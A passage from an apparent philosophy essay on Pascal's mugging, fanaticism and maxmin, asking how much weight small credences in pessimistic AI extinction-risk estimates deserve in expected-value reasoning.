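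Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, has tried to meet that objection by deriving the falling credence from experience. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* describes his proposal to start from a bell curve for how much good one's actions do. On such a curve, an effect more than ten standard deviations above the average has a probability below one in 10²³, so credence falls much faster than the claimed effect grows. But ordinary experience may be a poor guide to the size of the largest possible effects, and choosing a curve that practically rules out an extinction-sized effect means assuming most of what the argument is supposed to show.

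These replies work better against the mugger than against people who warn about AI. The mugger raises his offer every time Pascal refuses, and, as Hiller and Hasan note, someone with such powers would have little reason to take a wallet. Both facts make his story less believable. The replies are weaker against a researcher who gives a reason that others can check. Kaczmarek proposes that people may ignore outlandish possibilities, and contrasts a man who offers to save a quadrillion lives in another dimension by magic with a warlord who is withholding real medicine from millions of children. A panel could similarly reject claims that have no evidence or known mechanism behind them, which would exclude the mugger without excluding anyone just for giving a high number.

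### When the credence is a few percent

Ignoring pessimists about AI may not amount to ignoring a tiny probability. Many people who disagree with the pessimists would still give their view a few percent credence. Giving 3% credence to an estimate of 90% can add as much as 2.7 percentage points to one's own estimate of the risk, which is enough to matter in an ordinary expected value calculation. A government that rejects fanaticism and ignores every probability below 1 in 10,000 would still have to count the pessimists' view.

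Maxmin goes much further than fanaticism. For the precaution that cuts a catastrophe's risk by a tenth, a 3% credence in the 90% estimate adds at most 2.7 units to what the precaution is worth under expected value. Under maxmin, that estimate alone makes the precaution worth 90 units. If the credence falls to one in a million, the expected-value figure drops almost to zero, but the maxmin figure is still 90. A fanatic would need larger stakes to make up for the lower credence.

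Tiny probabilities do arise when one person asks how much they can reduce the risk. Tarsney compares this to voting, where a candidate has a reasonable chance of winning and a single vote changes that chance very slightly. A donor might lower the risk of extinction by one part in a billion, which would save about eight lives in expectation among people now alive, and vastly more if future generations count. Whether to prefer that to saving one life for certain is a question about fanaticism, and the donor would face it even if every expert agreed that the risk was 5%.
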